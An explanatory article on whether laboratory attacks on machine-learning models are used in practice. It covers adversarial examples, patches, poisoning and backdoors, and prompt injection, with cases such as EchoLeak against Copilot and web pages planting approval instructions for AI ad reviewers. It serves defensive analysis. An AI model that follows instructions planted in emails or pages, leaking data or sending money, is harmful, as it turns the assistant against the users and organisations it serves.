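# When laboratory attacks on AI systems became usable in the real world

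## Four ways to mislead an AI model

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. To build a program that tells cats from dogs, a developer supplies thousands of labelled photographs, and an automatic procedure finds a rule that fits them. Spam filters, face recognition, chatbots such as ChatGPT and the vision systems in cars are all built this way. Learning from examples also exposes these programs to attacks that traditional software does not face. Someone who can influence the examples, or the inputs the model receives later, may be able to steer its output without breaking into any computer. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning, and its first papers date from about 2004.

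An attacker can alter an input so that the model misreads it (an adversarial example), place a printed or built object in front of a camera (a physical patch), corrupt the data that a model is trained on (data poisoning), or plant text that a language model follows as an instruction (prompt injection). Researchers have shown that all four can work. Criminals and armies have since used some of these attacks, but others have rarely been used outside the laboratory.

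### Training and use

During training, a learning algorithm compares the model's answers on the training examples with the correct answers. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the total error. During deployment, the parameters normally stay fixed and the model receives new inputs, such as an incoming email or an unlabelled photograph.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks partly by the stage at which they occur. Poisoning happens during training, when an attacker may control some of the data, the labels or even the model's parameters. Adversarial examples, which NIST lists under "evasion", are used during deployment. Physical patches are also used during deployment, but the attacker changes the scene, and the camera turns that change into an input.

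In use, a language model receives one stretch of text, the prompt, and produces a continuation. In a commercial application, the prompt usually combines the developer's instructions with the user's request and, increasingly, with outside material the application has fetched, such as search results, a web page or an email. Instructions planted in that material can reach the model long after training has ended.

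### Adversarial examples and patches

In the usual example, a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a second photograph that looks identical to a human. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a paper on a common type of image model, still opens with this example.

Every model makes mistakes, and NIST leaves ordinary inaccuracy out of its catalogue of attacks. An adversarial example differs from an ordinary error because someone creates it deliberately. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the alterations to the input as small but "intentionally worst-case", meaning that someone has searched for the change that does the most damage. Random variation would seldom produce that change.

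Spam filters met the problem first. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, observed that spammers were already slipping innocent words into their messages, and analysed the practice as a game between a filter and an adversary. Their filter was of a standard type, naive Bayes, which learns from old mail how much more often each word occurs in spam than in legitimate messages. It scores a new message by adding up the evidence:

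score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The filter blocks a message if its score passes a threshold. Because the score is a plain sum, enough innocent words can outweigh the suspicious ones. In a test set with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 in their original form and all 481 after a simulated adversary added up to twenty words to each. A second filter, designed to counter this specific adversary, missed only 93, but its designers had specified the adversary's behaviour themselves.

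*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, treats this paper as the starting point but notes that other researchers had fooled fingerprint readers with artificial fingers earlier.

The term "adversarial example" came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They were trying to understand what image networks learn, not to break them. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that satisfies

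f(x + r) = l

where f stands for the network's classification and every pixel must keep a valid value. An exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it, and they found a suitable change for every image they tried. Most of the changes were barely visible.

Adversarial changes mislead a network far more effectively than random noise. In a test on handwritten digits, a network read none of the adversarial digits correctly. It still read 51% correctly when random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly legible to people. Some of the adversarial digits also misled networks that Szegedy and colleagues had trained separately, with error rates between 2% and 87% depending on the pair of models. This can help an attacker who cannot inspect the target model. Biggio and Roli report that their group independently found the same kind of attack in 2013 while studying how malicious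 files evade detection.

All of this assumes that the attacker can edit the digital file, but a physical patch works without that access. For example, stickers on a road sign can cause a vision system to read it as a different sign. Researchers built the first such objects in the second half of the 2010s. A patch can be visible to people, but it has to work when seen through a camera.

### Data poisoning and backdoors

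Many spam filters keep learning from the mail they receive. If an attacker sends such a filter spam full of everyday words, the filter may come to treat those words as signs of spam and start blocking legitimate messages. The attacker corrupts the data the filter learns from without altering its software. Biggio and Roli date the earliest poisoning attacks, including this one, to between 2006 and 2010.

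*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) extended the idea to the support vector machine, a more complex and widely used classifier. It separates two classes by placing the boundary so that the gap on either side is as wide as possible, so the examples nearest the boundary largely decide where it runs. The experiment used pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, and a training set of 100 images. Adding one image with a false label and a carefully computed appearance raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. An image with a false label but no such computation did much less harm. However, one image in a hundred is a large share of the data by the standards of modern collections.

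A backdoor is one possible result of poisoning, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. It is hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a chosen signal is present. For example, a model might read road signs correctly in every ordinary test but read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign carries a particular mark. A developer who checks the error rate has a fair chance of noticing an attack like the one from 2012, which made the classifier worse in general, but may miss a backdoor because the error rate can look normal.

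A backdoor does not always require poisoned data. An attacker can also tamper with a finished model and publish it for others to build on, as Biggio and Roli also describe. Unlike an adversarial example, which exploits a weakness the model has anyway, a backdoor works only because somebody prepared the model to respond to its signal.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a language model should treat as data but follows as an instruction. For example, if a user asks an assistant to summarise an email that contains a sentence addressed to the assistant, the model may follow that sentence, whereas a human secretary would recognise it as part of the email.

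The term "prompt injection" dates from 12 September 2022, when Simon Willison published *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, was given a text to translate but followed a command inside it instead. Willison argued that this was a security flaw because companies were already building products that joined their own instructions and a customer's words into a single string.

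The name alludes to SQL injection, an old attack on programs that paste a visitor's input into a database command, which leads the database to execute part of that input. Programmers can protect well against it by passing the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar protection in language models, but by April 2023 he thought this would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing designs. Pranksters had already found the flaw in a Twitter bot that a recruitment start-up released on 15 September 2022. The bot used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and they quickly got it to repeat nonsense and threaten the president.

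A jailbreak is an attempt to defeat the safety filters in the model itself, for instance to obtain advice that the model would normally refuse to give. Prompt injection attacks an application and requires a mixture of trusted and untrusted text. These are Willison's definitions, as reproduced in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. Willison (2024) complained about people who wrote "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

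Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two widely used catalogues of security threats, from OWASP and MITRE, define prompt injection more broadly and count jailbreaking as a form of it. The grouping makes some sense, since both attacks work through the wording of an input, but the narrower definition preserves an important difference. The person who jailbreaks a chatbot is usually its user and wants the output, whereas an injection typically turns the application against its developer or another user.

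In the 2022 examples, the attacker typed the text into the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker could mislead a model without using the application, by placing the text in a page, email or file that the model later reads on somebody else's behalf. This is called indirect prompt injection. They tried it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4, as well as on code-completion tools and applications they built themselves. The possible outcomes they described included theft of personal data, fraud, falsified summaries, and messages that spread from one email assistant to the next. Their qualitative demonstrations showed that the attack could work but did not measure how often it would.

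The vulnerability still has the same cause as it did in the models of 2023. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), applications put developer instructions and third-party data into one context with no reliable boundary between them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, whose work Willison summarised in August 2026, add a mechanism they call role confusion, in which models seem to judge where a passage comes from partly by its style. In their data, small stylistic changes that preserved the meaning cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 10%.

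### From the laboratory to the field

The five demonstrations from 2004, 2012, 2013, 2022 and 2023 showed that an attack can work, but nobody carried them out for gain. The earlier ones especially relied on conditions that a real attacker often cannot arrange.

Some laboratory attacks assumed that the attacker knew the model. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues simulated a spammer who knew every parameter of the filter, though they thought this unlikely to hold in practice. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption unrealistic and studied how much an outsider could learn about a filter by probing it. Biggio and colleagues gave their attacker the full training data. They admitted that this was "generally, an unrealistic assumption", but added that an attacker might substitute similar data. Even an outsider knows something about the model. Anyone who attacks an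 image classifier knows at least that it takes pixels as input, and usually knows what kinds of object it should recognise.

In an experiment, the altered file also reaches the model exactly as the researcher left it. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), which examined from inside Microsoft deployed systems with millions of users, found that outsiders often had no way to edit the pixels. Where they did, they could replace the whole image, so they had no reason to make subtle changes. With physical objects filmed on video, the model's output varied between frames, close to the attacker's goal in one and far from it in another.

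Researchers can also try more often than attackers outside the laboratory, and they risk less when they fail. A researcher can run an attack ten thousand times and report the best version, and a failed run uses only a little computing time. Evtimov and colleagues found that their attacks seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with complete knowledge of the software and the model. They therefore advised operators to stop answering anyone who submits several suspicious inputs. Outside the laboratory, a failed attempt may get the attacker's account blocked, alert the defenders, or worse. The attack must also be worthwhile. Even the adversary in the 2004 model gave up when disguising a message would cost more than getting it through was worth.

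Evtimov and colleagues concluded that the adversarial examples most common in the research literature were not a significant concern for deployed systems. Their evidence comes from one company and from a time before language-model applications were common. However, real attackers don't have to follow laboratory rules, such as the usual requirement in academic papers that changes to an input be tiny. Evtimov and colleagues considered cruder attacks both more probable and just as hard to stop.

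Prompt injection fits this pattern least well. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that it takes less technical skill and money than earlier attacks on models, and almost no knowledge of the model. It therefore lacks much of the difficulty that protected image classifiers from outsiders. An attacker may still not know which assistant will read the injected text, whether it will follow the instructions, or what it could do if it followed them.

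Five factors capture these differences between the laboratory and the field:

- Access is what the attacker can know about the target model and how often they can query it.
- Noise tolerance is how well an attack survives the changes its input undergoes before it reaches the model, such as compression of a file or a change of light on a printed patch.
- Targeting is the attacker's ability to choose which system the attack hits and what that system then does.
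- Reliability is how often an attack achieves its goal under field conditions.
- Permissions are the actions a system may take without further approval. They matter most for agents, language models that can act through tools, for example by running code or sending money, and that thieves have already turned against their owners.

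## What counts as operational use

An attack is clearly in use outside the laboratory when a thief steals money with it. Most published cases are harder to classify. Researchers sometimes harm nobody when they break into a product that millions of people use, and scammers sometimes plant instructions that no model follows. Headlines tend to call both "real-world" attacks.

An attack is in operational use when someone uses it for their own goal, outside any test, against a system they do not control. A company's attack on its own chatbot does not count, because the company controls the system. An attack by a red team, a group of specialists whom a company hires to attack its system, does not count because it is a test. A researcher who attacks a live product uninvited and then reports the flaw to its maker is also testing the product, so that attack does not count either.

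In other respects the definition is broad. It includes attacks made for amusement rather than money, such as the 2022 prank that made a recruitment firm's Twitter bot talk nonsense. It also includes text that a website owner plants to keep AI programs from copying the site, because the owner controls the page but not the programs that read it. The definition sets no minimum for damage and includes attacks that fail. Whether an attack succeeded is a separate question, better measured on a scale than as a yes or no.

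### Six steps from the laboratory to the market

MITRE, a not-for-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. In September 2025 MITRE began to give each technique one of three maturity levels, defined in MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets defenders sort the catalogue by these levels.

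A finer scale has six steps:

| Step | What the evidence has to show | Nearest ATLAS level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Works in a laboratory | Researchers mislead a model in an experiment they have set up themselves | Feasible |
| 2. Works on a real product | Researchers mislead a product that customers use | Demonstrated |
| 3. Attempted by a real attacker | Someone aims the attack, outside any test, at a system they do not control | Realized |
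| 4. Succeeded | The attacker achieves the goal, for example by obtaining money or data | Realized |
| 5. Repeated | Attackers succeed on several separate occasions | Realized |
| 6. Sold as a service | People who did not develop the attack can buy or rent it | None |

Steps one and two are proofs of concept, and operational use begins at step three. Step four requires the attacker to achieve their goal, not just mislead the model. If a planted instruction makes an assistant prepare a payment but the bank blocks the payment, the attack has not reached step four.

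The finer scale mainly divides up the "realized" level, which covers everything from one failed attempt to a fraud that succeeds every week. Under the ATLAS definition, an attacker must have used the technique, but it need not have worked. The level also applies to the technique as a whole. A job applicant who plants praise in a CV and a thief who plants an instruction to send money are both using prompt injection. One incident with a CV would be enough to make the technique "realized", but it wouldn't be evidence that the theft is possible. A claim about operational use should therefore name the kind of target and the attacker's goal as well as the technique. Evidence for this extra detail is often missing, because outsiders may be able to establish that somebody tried an attack without learning whether it worked.

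Attacks do not always go through the steps in order. The spammers whom Dalvi and colleagues described in 2004 were padding their messages with innocent words before anyone had analysed the technique in a laboratory. A criminal can also sell a tool before anyone has used it successfully.

### A real product without a known victim

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found a flaw, which they called EchoLeak, that let an outsider steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, by sending one email. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with the company's own documents and follow the instructions in the email. The data could then leave the company without anyone clicking on a link. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) says that the researchers reported the flaw privately, Microsoft deployed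 a fix on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June.

Nobody has identified a victim. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and Aim Security's co-founder Adir Gruss also indicated that it had affected no customers, Windows Central reported. The flaw's entry in a public register, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded "none" under exploitation. This is compatible with the high severity rating, which measures what an attacker could do with the flaw. The register also includes a statistical forecast of exploitation, which was still about 7% on 16 November 2026, eighteen months after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. That was higher than the forecast for 94% of the flaws covered.

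Later accounts made EchoLeak sound worse than it was. Reddy and Gujral report that nobody exploited it and that early disclosure prevented harm. Yet their title calls it a "real-world" exploit, and their introduction describes it as the first known case of prompt injection "being weaponized". Ten months later, Narayan, Singh and Baskar (2026), in *The Chronos Vulnerability*, wrote that EchoLeak had been "used for mass-scale data exfiltration". Nothing in the record supports this, and the only documented use was a test.

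The opposite claim, that the flaw affected no customers, also goes a little too far. BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) bases it on a lack of evidence. But a victim might not have noticed the theft, which Reddy and Gujral point out would have looked like a broken link or image. A company's own logs might not have revealed it either. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) describes a different flaw in the same product, which let users reach sensitive files without leaving an entry in the audit log. Microsoft repaired it without notifying customers, who therefore had no reason to suspect gaps in their logs. An unnoticed EchoLeak theft before May 2025 remains possible, but the known facts put the attack at step two.

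### An attempt and a price list

In December 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reported a web page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained text telling AI systems that check advertisements to approve it. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes the page as the first reported case of its kind. A scammer built the page for profit and aimed it at reviewers they did not control, so the attack reaches step three. It goes no further because Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such text had deceived an ad-checking system in real use.

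The same report's summary goes further, describing prompt injection through web pages as "actively weaponized". Unit 42 also found pages with instructions to delete data, make payments or leak sensitive information. It graded them by the attacker's intent because it had little evidence of which instructions had worked, so an instruction to destroy a database is rated critical even if no model ever followed it. Counts of planted instructions across the web also measure attempts rather than successes. Attackers did succeed against the coding assistant Cline and a cryptocurrency wallet tied to the chatbot Grok.

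According to Unit 42, earlier real-world cases had mostly been minor. Job applicants had planted recommendations in their CVs, scientists had tried to get AI referees to review their papers favourably, and website owners had tried to promote their pages or keep scrapers away. These all count as operational use in the strict sense. They show that people outside research had understood the principle and thought it worth trying, at least when they had almost nothing to lose.

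The email security firm Proofpoint found evidence of the last step on the scale but almost none of the middle ones. In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described advertisements on closed criminal forums for tools that plant hidden instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. Yet Proofpoint had not seen criminals use such instructions regularly or widely, and it thought it debatable whether an AI agent would process one of the sample PDF files as its makers intended.

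A seller collects the subscription whether or not the tool works, so a price list is weaker evidence of operational use than one documented theft. It does show that somebody expects customers, and the tool on sale lowers the skill a future attacker needs. Proofpoint suggests, in what it labels as speculation, that use is low because criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. It expects more of them to switch as companies install more AI applications worth attacking.

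### Why many published cases do not qualify

The older literature has the same gap between label and evidence. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) examines well-known "real-world" attacks on machine learning. Under its test, the event must take place in a business, government or other organisation that did not want it, and the perpetrator must intend harm.

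Most of the candidates came from the ATLAS case studies, and the rest were frequently cited papers. The selection excluded cases that had no second source and cases in which people had misled a system without algorithmic help, such as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to produce racist messages. Eight cases remained, and the last column below places each on the six-step scale.

| Case | What happened | Step |
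|---|---|---|
| Cylance virus scanner | Outsiders found a way to make the scanner accept malicious files, and disclosed it | 2 |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Outsiders built an imitation of the filter and used it to evade the original, then disclosed the flaw | 2 |
| Translation services | Researchers imitated a commercial model for one pair of languages by sending it queries | 2 |
| Patch on a hat | Researchers prevented a face recognition model from recognising the wearer | 1 |
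| Speaker verification | Researchers used a sound to make a system accept the wrong speaker | 1 |
| Face recognition data leak | A badly configured server exposed a company's code and training data | None: no known attack |
| Bing search results | Google accused Microsoft of copying its results, which Microsoft denied | None: nobody misled a model |
| Chinese tax invoices | Fraudsters passed face checks with stolen photographs and deepfakes, and obtained $77 million | At least 4 |

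Raff and colleagues raised up to six objections to each case. Some concern the event itself. The attack may have happened in a purely academic setting, researchers may have staged it without malice against a realistic system, or a third party may have reported the flaw to an owner who then fixed it. Others concern the motive. A real attacker might have had an easier route or might not have gained what they wanted. For example, the conspicuous sticker on the hat would draw attention to a wearer who is trying to avoid notice. The translation experiment covered one pair of languages, but such services offer more than a hundred languages. A thief would have to repeat the work over 5,000 times and might as well build a translation service from scratch.

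The remaining objection is that ordinary security measures outside the model could have largely prevented the attack. Raff and colleagues raise it against the Chinese fraud, the only one of the eight cases that was a crime with a known loss, because the tax office could have required people to register in person. The objection is relevant to their question of whether companies should pay for models that resist manipulation, but not to whether criminals used an attack. However, the fraudsters forged whole faces instead of computing slight alterations to an image, so the case is poor evidence for the kind of adversarial example common in the research literature.

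Leaving out Tay has a larger effect. The Twitter users' actions were operational use by the definition above, with or without an algorithm. Requiring an algorithm would also remove a large part of the record for prompt injection, because an attacker can write the text by hand. None of the eight cases involves prompt injection. Raff and colleagues circulated a first version of their analysis in 2023, before agents with access to money and code were common. Their scepticism is well founded for the attacks they studied, but it does not apply to attacks on agents.

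### Whether defenders should wait for victims

Raff and colleagues turned the shortage of real cases into advice by means of a simple cost calculation. Suppose a company can replace its model with a hardened one that no attacker can mislead but that makes more ordinary mistakes. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model and p the share of inputs that are attacks, all of which succeed against it. If every mistake costs the same, the hardened model pays off as long as its loss of accuracy, z, satisfies

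z < A × p

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and one input in a hundred is an attack, the hardened model has to be more than 94.05% accurate. If only one input in ten thousand is an attack, the hardened model's accuracy has to be less than a hundredth of a percentage point below the ordinary model's. Hardening also costs money because training can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. Raff and colleagues therefore advised most companies against it.

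The result depends on p, which a company can only estimate from an incomplete record, and on the assumption that all mistakes cost the same. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a loan approved for a fraudster, who may already have moved the money abroad, can cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary bad loan. If an attack is a hundred times rarer but a hundred times more expensive, the break-even point stays almost the same. A small number of known victims is therefore not enough to show that protection is a waste.

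Another difficulty is that by the time victims appear, the attackers have a working method and the defenders may need months or years to respond. Raff and colleagues concede much of this. They expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest way in if companies improve only their conventional security, and they advise governments, banks and firms that supply models to others to start preparing. Proofpoint found little use of the tools on sale, but warned defenders against complacency in the same report.

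The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma", meaning that AI capabilities advance faster than the scientific evidence about their risks. According to TechInformed, the report describes "if-then" commitments as one response. Under these commitments, a developer decides in advance which capability will trigger which safeguard, instead of waiting for harm.

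Organisations may also draw the wrong lesson from a period without major incidents. In December, Willison (2025) wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection until a spectacular case caused real economic harm. He was responding to an essay by Johann Rehberger, who applied Diane Vaughan's concept of the "normalization of deviance" to AI. An organisation that relaxes a safety rule without consequences comes to treat the relaxed rule as normal, until an accident happens. People have partly blamed this kind of failure for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

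EchoLeak is a good argument for acting early. Microsoft closed the flaw at step two, which may partly explain why there are no known victims, and customers had to do nothing. Without some limit, however, the same reasoning would justify any defence, whatever its drawbacks, against any attack that has ever worked in a laboratory. A demonstration on a real product is reason enough to adopt a defence with few drawbacks, but evidence that attackers are trying should carry much more weight when the defence would make the system noticeably worse for honest users.

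### Distortions in the record

People estimating how common these attacks are will probably use an incident database, but most of these databases mix tests with crimes. The AI Incident Database, a large collection that volunteers help maintain, held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It covers failures, misuse and harms of all kinds, many of which involved no attacker. It also includes BleepingComputer's article on EchoLeak, which says the flaw harmed no customers.

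The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into "incidents" and "hazards". An AI system writes the monitor's explanations, which the OECD does not present as its official view. OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) concerns a flaw that researchers at Radware had found and OpenAI had fixed. The monitor classed it as an incident "even though no exploitation was confirmed", because harm was possible. The title of OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) suggests that attackers had stolen data, but the entry describes flaws that a security company had discovered in Microsoft and Salesforce products. In OECD's *Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot Exposed at Black Hat USA* (2024), which covers research presented at a security conference, one explanation refers to actual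 harm and another only to a hazard.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) notes that ATLAS also draws on both real cases and red-team demonstrations. Including both is sensible in a catalogue meant to help defenders rehearse, but people who summarise it can easily lose the distinction. For example, EC-Council, which trains and certifies security professionals, credits ATLAS with 57 "real-world case studies".

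Much of the information comes from companies that profit from concern about attacks. Aim Security sells security tools for AI products, as Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025) points out, and Unit 42's summary ends with a list of Palo Alto Networks products. Schulhoff's *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* describes a typical sale, though it acknowledges that the description is somewhat speculative. A company's head of security keeps hearing that prompt injection is a serious problem and goes to a vendor. The vendor runs automated tests that find failures, then sells filters that are supposed to fix them.

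These firms also see attacks that nobody else can observe, so ignoring them would leave very little evidence. It helps to separate their observations from their advertising. Unit 42 admitted that it knew of no confirmed success against an ad reviewer, and Proofpoint that it had seen little use of the tools. These admissions are more credible than the headlines of the same reports because they weaken the firms' sales pitches.

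Victims, by contrast, have an incentive to keep quiet. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), which examined two incident databases, found that reporting to them was voluntary and unrewarded, and that fear of exposing private data could deter people from reporting. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) found that few databases cover AI security at all and that most rely on press articles instead of reports from the organisations concerned. That paper predicts this will change when laws such as the EU's AI Act make reporting compulsory. Until then, thefts that companies discover but don't disclose will usually go unrecorded.

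A victim of data poisoning may not know there is anything to report. Raff and colleagues searched for cases of poisoning by attackers without full knowledge of the target and found none. They suspect that such attacks are too difficult. But routine tests can miss a backdoor, so a successful attack could go unnoticed for years.

How much the silence proves depends on how likely a success is to become public. If that probability is d for each successful attack, and the attacks are independent, the chance that n successes all remain hidden is

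(1 − d)ⁿ

Suppose there have been ten successful attacks. If each had a 50% probability of becoming public, there is about a 0.1% chance that none is publicly known. If each had a 5% probability, the chance is about 60%. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured this probability for any attack on AI. But people soon notice when their wallet has been emptied, while the owner of a model with a backdoor may never see it triggered. A lack of known cases is therefore much weaker evidence against poisoning than against theft.

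## Access, cost and digital adversarial examples

Spammers were adding innocent words to their messages to get past filters before researchers had a name for the practice. Since 2013, researchers have developed far more powerful ways to alter a digital file so that a model misreads it. Criminals still mostly use tricks similar to those spammers used in 2004, partly because the strongest methods require knowledge of the model that outsiders rarely have, and partly because simpler methods are cheaper and often work well enough.

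### Three degrees of access

Most laboratory methods use the model's gradient, which shows how much a slight change to each pixel, word or byte of a particular input would raise the model's error. An attacker who can compute the gradient doesn't have to guess which changes will do the most damage. Computing it requires the model's parameters, so the attacker needs a copy of the model. Researchers call this full knowledge, or "white-box" access.

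An attacker who can only query a model has to learn from its answers. If a small alteration makes the model less confident that a photograph shows a panda, the attacker keeps it and tries another. This kind of "black-box" attack needs no copy of the model, but it takes many attempts, and even more if the service returns a label without a confidence score. An attacker with neither a copy nor any answers has to prepare the input without testing it on the target model and hope that it works.

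Researchers use the labels "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) compared the definitions in several papers. In one paper, the white-box attacker has the training data as well as the model. In another, the attacker doesn't have the training data but the attack is still called white-box, while a third paper uses "gray-box" for almost the same setup. In a fourth, the black-box attacker already has models trained for the same task. A success rate for a black-box attack therefore means little unless the reader knows what the attacker started with.

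Some deployed systems reveal less than any of these definitions assume. Apruzzese and colleagues, including a co-author at Meta, describe Facebook's four-layer spam detector. The first layers block large-scale activity, including the rapid querying that a black-box attack depends on. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision combines several layers and takes time to appear, so a spammer whose post disappears may not know which layer caught it or whether a model was involved.

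### Why attacks transfer between models

An attacker without access to the target model's parameters can train a substitute model, compute an attack on the substitute and try it on the target. This works when the two models have learned similar things. For example, two spam filters trained on similar mail will treat many of the same words as signs of a legitimate message, so a message that fools one will often fool the other.

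The gradient makes this more precise. Let L(x) be the target's error on an input x, and g the gradient of that error. For a small change r,

L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + r · g

An attacker who doesn't know g can use the gradient of the substitute instead. If they move the input a small distance ε in the direction of the substitute's gradient, the target's error rises by about

ε |g| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If both point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the substitute serves as well as the original. If they are at right angles, the attack gains nothing. The approximation holds only for small changes, but it helps to explain why Szegedy and colleagues' adversarial digits transferred so much better to some networks than to others.

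Companies sometimes make a good substitute easy to find. Raff and colleagues point out that many vision systems start from a network trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs, so outsiders can guess some of the details. Transfer is still much less reliable than an attack with full knowledge. They cite tests under realistic conditions, with imperfect knowledge of the target, in which at most 33% of attacks succeeded, compared with 100% when the attacker had the model.

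Query attacks also appear more effective in papers than against real services. Researchers have reported success rates of over 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested such attacks directly on commercial cloud services, found them less effective, and traced the difference to several common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

### How much access companies give

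*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry about what an outsider could do with those systems. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, and 201 participants answered all of them. It ran from April to July 2023, and the researchers recruited participants through social media, professional groups and personal contacts.

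The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let outsiders send inputs and see the results. Another 25.1% gave them no access to the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs. Only 4.1% let outsiders both submit inputs and inspect the model, as an evasion attack with full knowledge requires. The share rises to 34.6% for evasion attacks that don't require inspecting the model.

The number of queries matters too. Grosse and colleagues compared the limits that participants reported with the needs of eleven published query attacks:

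| Queries open to an outsider | Share of participants | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The remaining 19.1% gave no answer. Most of the published attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, and hardly any companies set a limit in that range. Query limits rule out the typical laboratory attack against about half of the systems. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers have assumed attackers have more access than they do. But about 24% of the systems allow at least 1,000 queries, which is enough for ten of the eleven attacks.

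These limits do not seem to be a deliberate defence. The access that participants reported had no statistically significant relationship with their knowledge of security or of attacks on AI. Grosse and colleagues suggest that access may depend on the business model or the application. A company that opens its model to customers for commercial reasons could therefore expose it to query attacks without anyone weighing the risk.

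The survey is limited because participants described their own systems and could report only the routes they knew about. About three quarters worked for companies based in Europe or North America. The survey also counts every system equally, whereas criminals care about the few that guard something valuable, such as spam filters and virus scanners, which have to accept files from strangers.

### Old tricks against new filters

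Attackers have unusually good access to virus scanners because vendors sell them to anyone. In July 2019 the Australian firm Skylight Cyber used this access to study Cylance PROTECT, a scanner that used a neural network to separate malicious programs from harmless ones. The researchers found text that the scanner associated strongly with harmless software. Adding this text to a malicious file often changed the verdict without changing the malware itself.

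Skylight said the method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. Cylance found a success rate of 50% in its own tests. The CERT Coordination Center reported Cylance's figure and another of about 85% in a public warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), and judged that an attack would take little effort in either case.

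The researchers who bypassed Cylance's AI malware detector had full access to the product but didn't need a gradient. Raff and colleagues call the bypass method a rediscovery of the "good word" attack on spam filters, which others had analysed fourteen years earlier. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, which reproduces the entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, classes the bypass as an exercise.

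The attack could easily have gone further, because Skylight published its report without first informing Cylance. Loeb (2019) complained about this in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. Three days later, Cylance released a fix that removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still use the remaining features to evade the model, because the weakness was common to this type of model.

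The bypass of Proofpoint's spam filter, also from 2019, came much closer to laboratory practice. The researchers trained an imitation of the filter on information about its judgements that it left in the emails it handled, then fooled the original with a transfer attack. But Raff and colleagues note that Proofpoint's system had other parts the researchers did not attack, so a message that fooled the model might still not have been delivered.

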